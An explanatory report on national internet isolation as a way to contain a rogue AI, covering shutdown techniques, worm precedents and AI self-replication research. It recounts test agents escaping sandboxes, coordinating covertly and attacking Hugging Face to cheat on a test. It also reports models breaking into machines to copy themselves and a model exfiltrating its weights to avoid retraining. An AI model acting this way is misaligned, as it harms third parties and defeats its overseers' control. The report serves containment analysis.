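# Cutting a country off from the internet to contain a rogue AI

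## What does cutting a country off from the internet involve?

National isolation means cutting the links between a country's computer networks and the rest of the world while the domestic network keeps working. Governments have used it mainly during protests and wars. Iran did so from 1 March to 26 May 2026, and Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026) followed the shutdown from outside the country in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control and in ways its developers and users did not intend. If one were copying itself from computer to computer abroad, a government might consider cutting its international links before any copy arrived. No government has yet done this against an AI. Whether it could work depends first on what the order would require, who would carry it out and how long they would need.

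### How a packet crosses a border

The internet consists of many networks whose operators agree to carry one another's traffic. A single operator, such as an internet provider or a university, controls each network, which engineers call an autonomous system. *BGP in 2025* (2026), a yearly review from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, counted about 77,900 autonomous systems in January 2026. About 11,400 of them carried traffic for other networks, and the rest carried only their own.

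When someone opens a foreign website, their computer first needs the site's numerical address. It sends the site's name to a resolver, a server that the person's own provider usually runs, and the resolver finds the address through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of site names. The computer then sends its request as packets, small units of data that each carry the sender's address and the destination's. Every router on the way looks up the destination in a table and forwards the packet one step. A packet for another domestic network may pass through an internet exchange point, a building where many networks connect to swap traffic. A packet for a foreign site travels to an international gateway and leaves the country over a land cable, a submarine cable or, much less often, a satellite link. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, counts about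 500 submarine cables. They carry over 99 per cent of the data traffic between continents, according to the foreword of the agency's cable-resilience report (ITU, 2026).

The routers fill their tables using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. A neighbour compares the announcement with those it has already stored, picks the best path and announces it to its own neighbours, with itself as the next step. When a network withdraws an announcement, each neighbour looks for another path among its stored announcements and, if it has none, sends a withdrawal to its own neighbours. In January 2026, APNIC counted about 1.05 million routes in the global table for IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems.

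Almost everything people do online needs a route in both directions. When someone opens a foreign website, the reply is sent to that person's address, so foreign networks need a route back into the country. A government can break the exchange by disrupting the route in, the route out, the directory that translates website names into addresses, or the cable itself.

### What outsiders can measure

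Most public knowledge of national shutdowns comes from people who watch from abroad. The Georgia Institute of Technology runs one of the main monitors, Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA). IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* explains that the project checks public routing data every five minutes to see which blocks of addresses networks still announce. It also uses active probing, sending small test messages to about 4.2 million blocks of addresses at least once every ten minutes and recording which blocks answer. Its "telescope" collects the stray traffic that millions of machines constantly emit. If the number of senders in one country suddenly falls, the missing machines can probably no longer reach networks abroad. Companies such as Kentik and Cloudflare also provide data on traffic volume.

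These signals show whether a country can exchange traffic with the world, but not whether two people inside it can still reach each other. Finding that out would require measuring from inside the country, which IODA notes the authorities in Iran could treat as sedition.

### Withdrawing the routes

In a route withdrawal, networks stop announcing their addresses over BGP, so networks in the rest of the world have no route to them. Packets may still leave the country for a while, but neither replies nor other traffic from abroad can get in.

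The classic case is Egypt, where providers withdrew nearly all their routes on the night of 27 January 2011, amid mass protests. According to Lantern, which summarises measurements by Dainotti and colleagues, about 2,500 of 2,928 visible address blocks disappeared within 20 minutes, starting at 22:12 GMT, and only 176 remained by 23:30. The monitoring firm Renesys, in a post quoted in LWN's *Egypt Leaves the Internet (Renesys blog)* (2011), described the withdrawals as virtually simultaneous. The post's conclusion that no valid path into the country's providers remained was slightly too strong, because CircleID (2011) listed seven networks that were still announcing just under 300 routes between them, and one provider, Noor Data Networks, seemed unaffected.

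Unless all foreign traffic runs through one gateway, every operator with its own foreign links must withdraw its own routes, so an order to disconnect the country is in practice a set of orders to separate companies. Disconnecting and reconnecting are both quick when every operator complies. When Egypt came back on 2 February, more than 2,500 address blocks reappeared in under half an hour. The process takes longer if operators don't act together. During Iran's shutdown of November 2019, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found 85 per cent of the country's allocated address blocks still visible on 17 November, 62 per cent on the 20th and 55 per cent on the 21st. IODA also observed large differences in when individual providers acted.

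Withdrawal is hard to hide, because the drop shows up in routing tables, probing and traffic. It is also crude. An operator can spare a whole block of addresses, but it cannot keep one hospital connected to one foreign supplier while cutting off the hospital's neighbours in the same block. PEARG, a research group of internet engineers who study privacy, calls network disconnection the crudest censorship technique and says governments normally keep it for times of severe unrest. Few governments use it. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) cites work by Master and Garman, who compared eight methods across 70 countries and found interference with BGP the least common. They suspected that governments avoid it because a change in announcements affects routers outside the censor's own network.

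### Filtering at the border

A government can also leave the route announcements in place and discard the traffic. The simplest tool is a null route, which makes a router drop all traffic to or from listed addresses. Filtering appliances can block more selectively, by address, port or site name. Deep packet inspection equipment examines the traffic passing through it and can block it by type or content.

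Who must carry out the cut depends on how the national network is built. In Iran, the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company runs the gateway that carries nearly all foreign traffic, so one organisation can cut off every provider at once. In a country with many independent gateways, each operator has to install and configure its own equipment. The results then vary between providers because each interprets the order differently, according to *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns* (Björksten, 2022), written for the digital-rights organisation Access Now.

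Closing even a single gateway takes time. Madory (2026), in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*, used traffic data from the network-monitoring company Kentik to time Iran's shutdown of 8 January 2026. Traffic began to fall sharply at 16:30 UTC and had almost stopped by 18:45, two and a quarter hours later. This was slower than Egypt's withdrawal, even though Iran's government had years of practice. Null routes need little preparation, but selective filtering needs a lot. Björksten describes national deployments as projects that require heavy investment, design work with the vendor and constant maintenance. A government without the equipment could not improvise selective filtering in an emergency.

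Filtering leaves the routes up, so the authorities can still let particular users and services through, which they could not do if they withdrew all the routes. They can use a blocklist, which blocks only named sites, addresses or types of traffic, or a whitelist, which blocks everything except approved users, sites or services.

A blocklist stops only what the censor has already identified, so software that moves to a new address gets through until somebody updates the list. A whitelist blocks anything unfamiliar by default, including every legitimate service that nobody thought to approve. Censors have whitelisted types of traffic as well as destinations. PEARG cites a filter that Iran deployed in 2020, which allowed only three protocols on specific ports and cut any connection it could not identify. Blocklists can block legitimate services too, as when China dropped all packets to the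 code-hosting site GitHub for three days because of a single repository. Neither kind of list guarantees much about what travels inside a permitted connection, particularly an encrypted one.

Border filtering is easy to miss from outside. On 8 January, Madory reports, responses to IODA's probes fell to zero while 98 per cent of Iran's IPv4 address space stayed in the routing tables. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found the same pattern with their own probes during the later shutdown, when about 97 per cent of address blocks did not reply. They note that ordinary firewalls and unused addresses also produce no reply. They argue that the cut was central because the lack of replies was nearly uniform from five cities around the world, lasted for weeks and ended everywhere within the same 18-hour window.

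The study also found two reasons that counts of surviving machines can mislead. After each of the 2026 shutdowns, the scanning service Censys listed about 3.6 times as many Iranian hosts as before the first one. Most of the extra hosts did not exist. A device at the border was sending identical 46-byte replies for whole blocks of addresses, including some that no machine can hold. Other apparent survivors were real but were outside Iran. ArvanCloud, a content-delivery network, appeared as Iranian in address databases, yet about 98 per cent of the observed paths to it ran through foreign sites and never passed through the Iranian gateway. This also matters to a government trying to keep something out, because part of what it counts as its country's internet may be outside the border.

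### Disabling name resolution

Interference with DNS removes a site's directory entry or replaces it with a false one, leaving cables and routes unchanged. Those who run the resolvers must make the change. In most countries that means every internet provider, and Björksten expects patchy results wherever the state does not control them. Some states maintain their own resolvers and can make the change centrally. *YouTube, WhatsApp blocked in Russia* (Strelnikov, 2026) reports that Russia's regulator did this in February 2026, when it removed youtube.com from its DNS servers.

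The change takes effect as soon as the operator makes it, except where devices have already stored an answer. It works by site name, so a censor can use it to block a single messaging service. It is also weak, because a user can switch to a foreign resolver, connect through a virtual private network (an encrypted tunnel to a server abroad) or, for some sites, type in the numerical address. Meduza (2026) reports that removing YouTube from Russia's system did not by itself block the site completely. PEARG recounts that when Turkey used a DNS block on Twitter in March 2014, people got round it so easily that the service grew more popular, until providers also blocked its numerical addresses and began to hijack queries to foreign resolvers.

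Mistakes can also spread widely. In January 2014, a faulty setting in China's system sent every request that passed through the national firewall to one domain. PEARG describes the result as perhaps the largest internet outage in history.

DNS blocking is weaker against software than against people, because a program that carries a list of numerical addresses does not need to look them up. Monitoring routing and reachability does not reveal a DNS block, so investigators have to send queries through a connection inside the country and compare the answers with those received elsewhere.

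### Cutting cables or power

The last method is to disable the hardware. The operator of a cable landing station can switch off its equipment, a utility can cut the electricity, or somebody can cut the fibre, as happened in Malawi during the vote count after its 2019 elections. The effect is immediate because no software change has to spread. Björksten says a government may prefer this method because it trusts a local power company more than a foreign-owned telecoms firm, or because it wants to pass the outage off as an accident.

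The effect of cutting a single cable depends on geography. ITU's *International Advisory Body approves landmark report to strengthen submarine cable resilience* (2026) points out that many countries, especially small island states, depend on a small number of cable systems. A large country with many land borders would have to find and close far more links. In either case, severing a cable disconnects everyone who relies on it until a crew can repair it. After a fire, which Orange called sabotage, at one of the company's technical centres in Abidjan in 2018, service stayed down for weeks.

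Cutting the power takes down domestic networks as well as connections abroad. It is also the only one of the four methods that can stop an AI system from running, since the others leave computers on and only limit what they can reach. However, data centres usually have generators and would be among the last places to lose power.

Monitors detect a loss of connectivity but struggle to establish its cause, and backup power can mislead them. IODA's *Why Internet Monitoring Matters* describes an outage in Chile during which the routing tables barely changed because the core of the network still had electricity. Other signals showed that ordinary users were offline.

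Satellite links bypass all the measures at the cable and the gateway. A rooftop terminal can send traffic through a satellite to a ground station in another country. Madory notes that Starlink has operated in Iran for more than three years without a telecoms licence or permission to use the radio spectrum. To block these links, a government has to find the terminals or jam the signal.

### Isolation, blackout and a network that can run alone

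The word "blackout" is more useful when reserved for a shutdown that stops domestic as well as foreign traffic, although news reports often apply it to any of these events. Under national isolation, people can still pay bills, message one another and read local sites. The same government may cause either, and not always on purpose. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that in June 2025 Iran filtered traffic at the national gateway, cut international traffic by about 90 per cent and kept selected domestic services running. In January 2026 the initial shutdown took down the domestic network too. According to the monitoring group Project Ainita, cited by IODA, the authorities seemed to have rushed it.

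Closing the gateway is therefore easier than building a domestic network that still works afterward, which takes years. In 2012, Iran was already building its National Information Network, a domestic network designed to run without the global internet. Madory and a colleague mapped it that year from servers inside the country. They found that its operators had used private addresses, which the public internet does not route, so machines on the network could not receive connections from abroad.

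Domestic providers first need ways to exchange traffic without routing it through another country. Websites then need name servers inside the country. If a bank hosts its website in the capital but the servers that hold its DNS records are abroad, customers cannot find the site once stored answers expire. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (2025) cites earlier research that found most of the ten largest DNS providers were American.

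A browser opens an encrypted connection only if the site presents a certificate from an authority that the browser trusts. Certificates expire, and many sites renew them automatically with an authority in another country. An isolated state would therefore also need its own authority, and it would have to persuade or compel people to install that authority's credentials on their devices. PEARG warns that a government can force such an authority to issue false certificates and so read encrypted traffic.

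Hosting is probably the largest problem. Many domestic services run on foreign cloud platforms or load parts of their pages from foreign servers, and a site can fail because one of those parts is missing. Card payments need domestic clearing, and shops need terminals that do not check each purchase with a computer abroad. Software updates would also stop. A few days without them may not matter, but it could matter a lot in an emergency involving an AI that can exploit software flaws, because the country would not receive foreign fixes for those flaws unless it had arranged for someone to bring them in and check them.

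### Two kinds of kill switch

An internet kill switch is any legal or technical power to order a national shutdown. The phrase was in use in American politics by 2011, when Senator Joe Lieberman and others were promoting the idea. LWN predicted that year that politicians would see Egypt's disconnection as vindicating it. An AI kill switch stops a particular AI system. According to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, was still in committee in September 2026. It would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested chips that work only while they receive a regular signal from the authorities.

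The two differ in what they act on. An internet kill switch works on the connections of a territory, whatever happens to run there. An AI kill switch works on one system, and somebody has to control the machines that run it or at least know where they are. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall that a local cut-off is technically trivial, a matter of unplugging a cable, and that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. (Attacks on global routing and DNS as a way to stop an AI are a different proposal again, because they would reach far beyond one country's own links.)

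A government that cannot switch off a rogue AI abroad may still be able to disconnect its own country from the global internet. This would be containment, an attempt to stop the AI from spreading or coordinating further, and not eradication, the removal of copies that already run. Any copy already inside the country would keep running, and the better the country had prepared its domestic network to work in isolation, the more working machines that copy could still reach.

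## How would a rogue AI spread, and which steps need an open border?

Cutting a country off from the internet can interrupt a rogue AI only at the steps that need a connection across the border. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, gave the first detailed account of how such an AI might spread. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published it in November 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises the threat as AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. An agent is a model running inside software that lets it act, for instance by entering commands on a computer.

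A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run a copy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists four abilities an AI would need to replicate on its own: getting its weights out of its developer's storage, starting them on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping its copies running for long periods. An AI could do all of this inside one country, so the border matters only when the next suitable machine or useful instruction is abroad.

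### Tests of self-copying

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test the four abilities, and gave it to five leading models in 2025. They concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly.

RepliBench scored each ability separately. Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence in May 2026, including the break-in. One machine ran the model, and a second ran a web application with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers prompted the model to break into the second machine and install a working copy of a model there. They counted a success only if the new copy answered requests. Qwen3.6-27B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs. A larger Qwen model refused the task in 77 runs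 and succeeded in 9 of the other 47. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 per cent of the runs it did not refuse, while Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6 per cent. The Claude models installed Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own.

The researchers then rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B in Canada with a single prompt and did not intervene again. It copied itself to the American machine, the new copy broke into the Finnish one, and the copy there broke into the Indian one. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes. Iran needed about 2 hours 15 minutes to close its gateway in January 2026, so a government that waited for news of the first copy abroad might not finish in time.

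A real outbreak would probably reach any particular country more slowly. The researchers had placed a vulnerable machine at each stop and pointed each copy to the next one. None of the targets had the firewalls or intrusion detection that a company would normally use, and each stored its own login details where the model could find them. Few servers on the internet have the graphics processors a model needs. Air and colleagues think finding and breaking into such servers is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, and they did not test a search for targets. But each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. An AI that did find suitable machines could copy itself many times before anyone detected it.

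These tests measure what a model can do when told to, not whether it would try on its own. The evidence that Air and colleagues collect on the second question is mixed. In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus moved its own weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after researchers had trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5 per cent. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations.

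### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI attacked another company's systems without being told to. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents ran in sandboxes, closed test environments that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had left out some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

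In May, agents in training started leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. The next day OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server, which erased the notes. The tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July the agents found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. Similarly, the problem could return if a country ended its isolation while the same AI was still active abroad.

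About 1,200 agents used the new board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share AI models and datasets, because they were trying to cheat on the test and expected to find useful material there. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for its internal network, cloud accounts and messaging system.

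The damage to users was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets. The company's later timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes, adds that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to the tests. The damage could have been much greater, because people all over the world download models from Hugging Face, and a tampered one could have entered many countries as an ordinary download.

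Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The company put their time inside its own systems at roughly two and a half days, in a passage quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The record ends after its security team cut network access on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The cut may not fully explain why the agents stopped, because METR found that many of their runs had already ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish.

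OpenAI still did not know that its own models were responsible. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it could not identify the model involved, and OpenAI got in touch the next day only as a customer concerned about its data. Meanwhile, agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that by 19 July the agents had administrator control of a research cluster and could read 956 stored secrets. A security alert that day started the investigation that linked the two incidents on 20 July, 12 days after the agents had reached the internet. A government that depends on a foreign developer to warn it might have to wait at least as long.

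OpenAI then stopped the test, removed accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. It also blocked all outbound network access from its research workloads, at least initially. Both companies cut connections only on their own networks. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that the whole family of research models was shut down and had locked away the weights, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

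OpenAI was able to end the incident because the models were running on its own infrastructure. The agents used a customer's application on another company's cloud as a base for the attack, but they directed the attack from OpenAI's test runs. The incident was therefore a remote intrusion rather than rogue replication. If copies had been running independently on other people's machines, stopping the test would not have stopped them.

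When investigating the attack, Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. A country without foreign links could not use models hosted abroad at all, so it would need capable models at home before the cut.

Similar incidents happened in 2026. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. OpenAI described a separate case in which a model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a day before it acknowledged its role in the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The security company Sysdig documented what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack, and Fortune (2026) reports that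 a later version targeted trained AI models on company networks. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the Hugging Face breach. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

### Five routes into a country

A rogue AI spreading abroad could endanger a country in five ways. Its weights could enter the country, or it could break into domestic systems remotely. Copies inside and outside the country could coordinate. Copies could already be running on domestic machines, and people or firms inside the country could help the AI.

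**Weights copied in from abroad.** An online transfer needs a connection only until it finishes. Each copy in Palisade's tests could then run without one, and isolating the country does not stop a copy that has already arrived. A slow connection delays the transfer but does not rule it out. The larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, small enough to carry in on a pocket-sized drive.

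Sometimes the weights don't need to cross the border. In a few of Palisade's runs, the agent worked out that the model was public and downloaded it from Hugging Face, though nobody had suggested this. If domestic servers already held the same model, a rogue AI built on it would need to bring in only its instructions and some supporting software. Air and colleagues also describe a "worm" that Cohen and colleagues built in 2024. It consisted only of a prompt and spread between applications that already used language models, without moving any weights.

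**An intrusion run from abroad** depends on an open border more than any other route, because the attacker has to send commands and receive results across it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept sending new instructions to the servers they had compromised. If those servers had been in a country that cut its links, the agents could no longer have directed them from outside. But the stolen credentials would still have worked for anyone inside the country, and software that needed no further instructions would have kept running.

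A partial cut would be less reliable. Hugging Face found that the agents had passed their commands through ordinary public web services, including its own site. A whitelist that approved one of those services for legitimate users could also let commands like these through.

**Coordination between copies.** Copies on opposite sides of a border need some connection to work together, but it can be slow and intermittent. The agents at OpenAI exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, roughly ten a minute, and written messages at that rate use very little bandwidth. The agents had improvised their message board on a server that OpenAI had provided for a different purpose, so a censor might not find such coordination where it expected to.

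Cutting this route could still be worthwhile. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents dividing up the work and sharing what they found. One agent paused because the attack seemed unauthorised, then carried on after another posted a message to proceed. Isolation would cut domestic copies off from such help and pressure from abroad, but they could still message one another.

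**Copies already inside the country** can run without a cross-border link, because isolation leaves in place the electricity and hardware they need. If the country has an AI developer, the first rogue copy might even start there, so isolation might protect the country's neighbours more than its own people. METR has studied whether new models could launch unauthorised deployments inside the companies that build them. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a tester on that project spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for ways a hostile Claude could do this undetected.

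**Help from people and firms.** A supporter can carry a drive into the country, rent computing power in a company's name or connect an unlicensed satellite terminal. The first two need no live connection across the border, and the third creates a new one outside the government's control. The helper may have ordinary motives. Air and colleagues argue that criminals and state-aligned groups have reasons to deploy self-replicating agents deliberately, such as evading sanctions or gathering intelligence.

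An AI might also seek help from people who do not know what they are dealing with. During the July incident, one agent asked the others to approve emailing a dataset's owner to request access. Another rejected the idea as improper, and the agents did not go through with it. The episode suggests that a model may think of recruiting a person without being prompted to.

### Data centres and scattered machines

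How much isolation could help also depends on the hardware the AI needs. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests runs on two data-centre processors, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. The smaller one needs only one older processor, at $1 to $2 an hour, and Air and colleagues consider it small enough for high-end consumer graphics cards. The most capable models may need far more equipment and specialised facilities.

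An AI that needs a large data centre has few places to run in most countries. A government could list the sites and ask their operators to check what is running. If they found no rogue AI, the remaining danger would come mostly from abroad, over the internet links that isolation would cut. The developer or cloud company hosting the AI might also be able to switch it off, as OpenAI did.

An AI that can run on scattered small machines is harder to contain. It could spread to universities, small companies and eventually homes, where no single operator could find all the copies, and each copy could keep working after the border closed. Models that fit on such machines are usually less capable, but the gap can be small. In Palisade's test, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4, a leading commercial model released in March 2026, each succeeded in 33 per cent of runs.

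Air and colleagues suggest that a large rogue system might train a smaller model to imitate it, or switch to a different model that needs less hardware. A large system abroad could then direct small copies inside a country. Cutting the country off would separate them, leaving the small copies with the instructions and abilities they already had.

### How severe would this be?

Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) distinguishes three degrees of losing control over an AI. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and has the most severe outcomes possible, such as human extinction.

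The researchers first reviewed 130 works and found 12 scenarios concrete enough to price, with estimates from $30 billion to $550 trillion. For a lower bound, they then used a threshold from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. Adjusted for inflation, that is about $1.4 billion, far below even the lowest estimate.

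The Hugging Face incident was probably a Deviation. The companies brought it under control within weeks, and the harm they describe looks well below $1.4 billion, although the cost of OpenAI's delayed research is hard to judge. A rogue AI with copies running independently in several countries would come closer to Bounded loss of control, if it was causing serious damage and governments still had some way to contain it. National isolation makes most sense in this situation. It would offer much less protection in the Strict cases, because a threat such as an engineered pandemic could enter a country that had cut every cable.

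The dollar threshold is a poor guide to when a government should act. Stix and colleagues classify events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm, but they use the same economic estimate for both. A rogue AI might spend its first days quietly copying itself and become very hard to remove, yet still be classed as a Deviation because it had caused almost no financial loss. If a government waited for losses to reach $1.4 billion before closing the border, copies might already be running inside the country.

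## Has cutting networks ever stopped self-spreading software?

The closest precedent for a rogue AI that copies itself across borders is the computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine without human help. Worms swept the internet in 1988, 2001 and 2003, and each time operators cut links or blocked traffic. This protected some networks but did not stop any of the outbreaks, mainly because the operators acted too late.

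### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto an internet of about 60,000 computers. It broke in through flaws in two widely used programs, by guessing weak passwords, and through machines that accepted each other's users without a password. It destroyed no data, but it infected the same machines repeatedly until many were too overloaded to use. Nobody knows how many machines it infected. The press figure of 6,000 came from a guess that the worm had infected a tenth of MIT's machines, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. A Harvard researcher who asked users around the network put the total at 1,000 to 3,000.

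A few gateways, known as mail bridges, joined MILNET, the US military's network for unclassified traffic, to the research network ARPANET. A chronology in the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) records the worm on a machine at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, a MILNET site, at 23:45 that night. The Defense Communications Agency closed the mail bridges at 11:30 the next morning, almost 12 hours later, and reopened them at 11:00 on 4 November. Staff at the defence research agency DARPA wrote in a memo that the infection had already spread to MILNET when the bridges closed. The worm's activity had looked routine to the people monitoring the network, who learned of the attack only from outside calls early on 3 November.

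Isolation worked better for single sites. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, their account of the response at MIT, Eichin and Rochlis (1989) rated full disconnection inconvenient but simple and very effective. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory cut its connections during the night, had fixes on all its computers by noon and rejoined the network the next day. But disconnecting did nothing about infections already inside a site. At MIT's Statistics Center, staff tried for some time to remove the worm while their machines kept reinfecting one another.

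Disconnection also delayed news of the fix. Many sites turned off their mail because the worm was spreading through a mail program. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake, since the worm had other ways in and the mail carried the instructions for stopping it. At 03:34 on 3 November, Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted an anonymous warning with three protective steps. It got stuck at a machine that relayed mail for other sites and was offline for most of the crisis. Eichin and Rochlis say the warning took about 26 hours to reach MIT, but the time stamps they print with it imply about 50. By the time it arrived, programmers at Berkeley had already published fixes for both software flaws.

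MIT and Berkeley never cut their outside links, and they compared findings through the night as they analyzed the worm. GAO concluded that disconnecting had been effective in the short run but had made it harder to communicate about fixes. Experts who met on 8 November recommended a bank of telephone lines that could broadcast warnings and patches if the network went down. A country planning to isolate itself would need a similar backup.

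### Code Red

The Code Red worm infected web servers running Microsoft software. Microsoft had released a patch on 26 June 2001, but many owners had not installed it when a fast-spreading version appeared on 19 July. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reports that this version infected more than 359,000 addresses in under 14 hours. At its peak, it took over about 2,000 machines a minute.

Some operators blocked all incoming web requests, and others filtered out requests that contained the worm's code. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, reports that these measures gave limited protection to parts of the internet but did not stop the spread. The first wave ended because the worm's author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight and attack the White House website. The worm began spreading again on 1 August and reached about 275,000 addresses that day. This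 was fewer than in the first wave, probably because owners had installed patches in between.

Blocking did defeat the worm's attack on the White House website. Woodfield (2001), writing on a mailing list for network operators, explained that the worm contained the site's numerical address and checked that the site was responding before attacking. The administrators moved the site to a new address and had traffic to the old address discarded, so the worm went dormant. Woodfield expected that the next worm of this type would not have the same weaknesses.

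The US Defense Department came closest to isolating itself as a country would. Its main unclassified network connected to the internet through only 13 gateways, all controlled by one agency. After officials identified the 19 July attack, they ordered military websites to cut their connections to the public, according to DVIDS, the military's news service. Route Fifty's *Defense reopens public Web sites* (2001) reports that most of the sites closed for four days in July and again throughout August. Staff could still use the internet, and the agency could open individual addresses for essential business. The department recorded only 250 infections among its 2.5 million computers.

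That is the best result on record, but it is hard to say how much of it came from the closure. The department did the counting itself. Most of the 2.5 million computers were probably not running the vulnerable server software, and administrators were installing patches at the same time. The closure was also meant to keep the gateways working, since the worm's traffic had pushed some processors from about 10 to 80 or 90 per cent of capacity. Officials defended the decision but expected to be more selective next time, according to Nextgov's *DOD defends Web site shutdown* (2001).

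### Slammer

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, appeared on 25 January 2003 and spread through a flaw in Microsoft database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for the earlier Code Red worm. Within ten minutes, Slammer had infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all. It spread faster because it fitted into a single packet and didn't have to wait for a reply from each address it tried, as Code Red did, so each infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed.

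Within an hour, many sites were blocking the Slammer worm. Conditions for filtering were close to ideal because Slammer used a port (a numbered channel for one type of traffic) that few important services needed. The filters relieved network congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, reports that the congestion affected emergency-call terminals in Bellevue, Washington, and part of Bank of America's cash-machine network. It adds that if Slammer had used the port for web traffic or DNS, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm.

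National shutdowns are slow compared with fast-spreading worms. Egypt's internet providers took 20 minutes to withdraw most of their routes in 2011, twice as long as the Slammer worm needed to infect nearly every machine it could. Iran took two and a quarter hours to close its gateway in January 2026, long enough for the number of infected machines to grow about twelvefold at the Code Red worm's early rate.

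### Estonia and Stuxnet

After Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn in April 2007, attackers used hijacked computers around the world to flood Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers with requests. Some of the targets blocked traffic from abroad, which kept their sites usable for people in Estonia but cut off customers and readers elsewhere. Blocking helped because the foreign traffic had to keep arriving to do any damage, whereas a worm needs to get through only once.

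Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, reached machines that had no internet connection to cut. It targeted the control systems of the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, so its makers designed it to travel on USB drives as well as across local networks. It could recognise the plant's controllers and change the speed of the centrifuges without further instructions. Building it took detailed knowledge of the plant and probably the resources of a state.

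### How quickly and how widely to block

Moore and colleagues used *Internet Quarantine*, which they published in 2003, to work out what it would take to contain a worm. They simulated one like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among the roughly 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. If *i* is the infected share of the vulnerable machines and β is the rate at which one infected machine would infect others while nearly all are still clean, the outbreak follows

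d*i*/d*t* = β*i*(1 − *i*)

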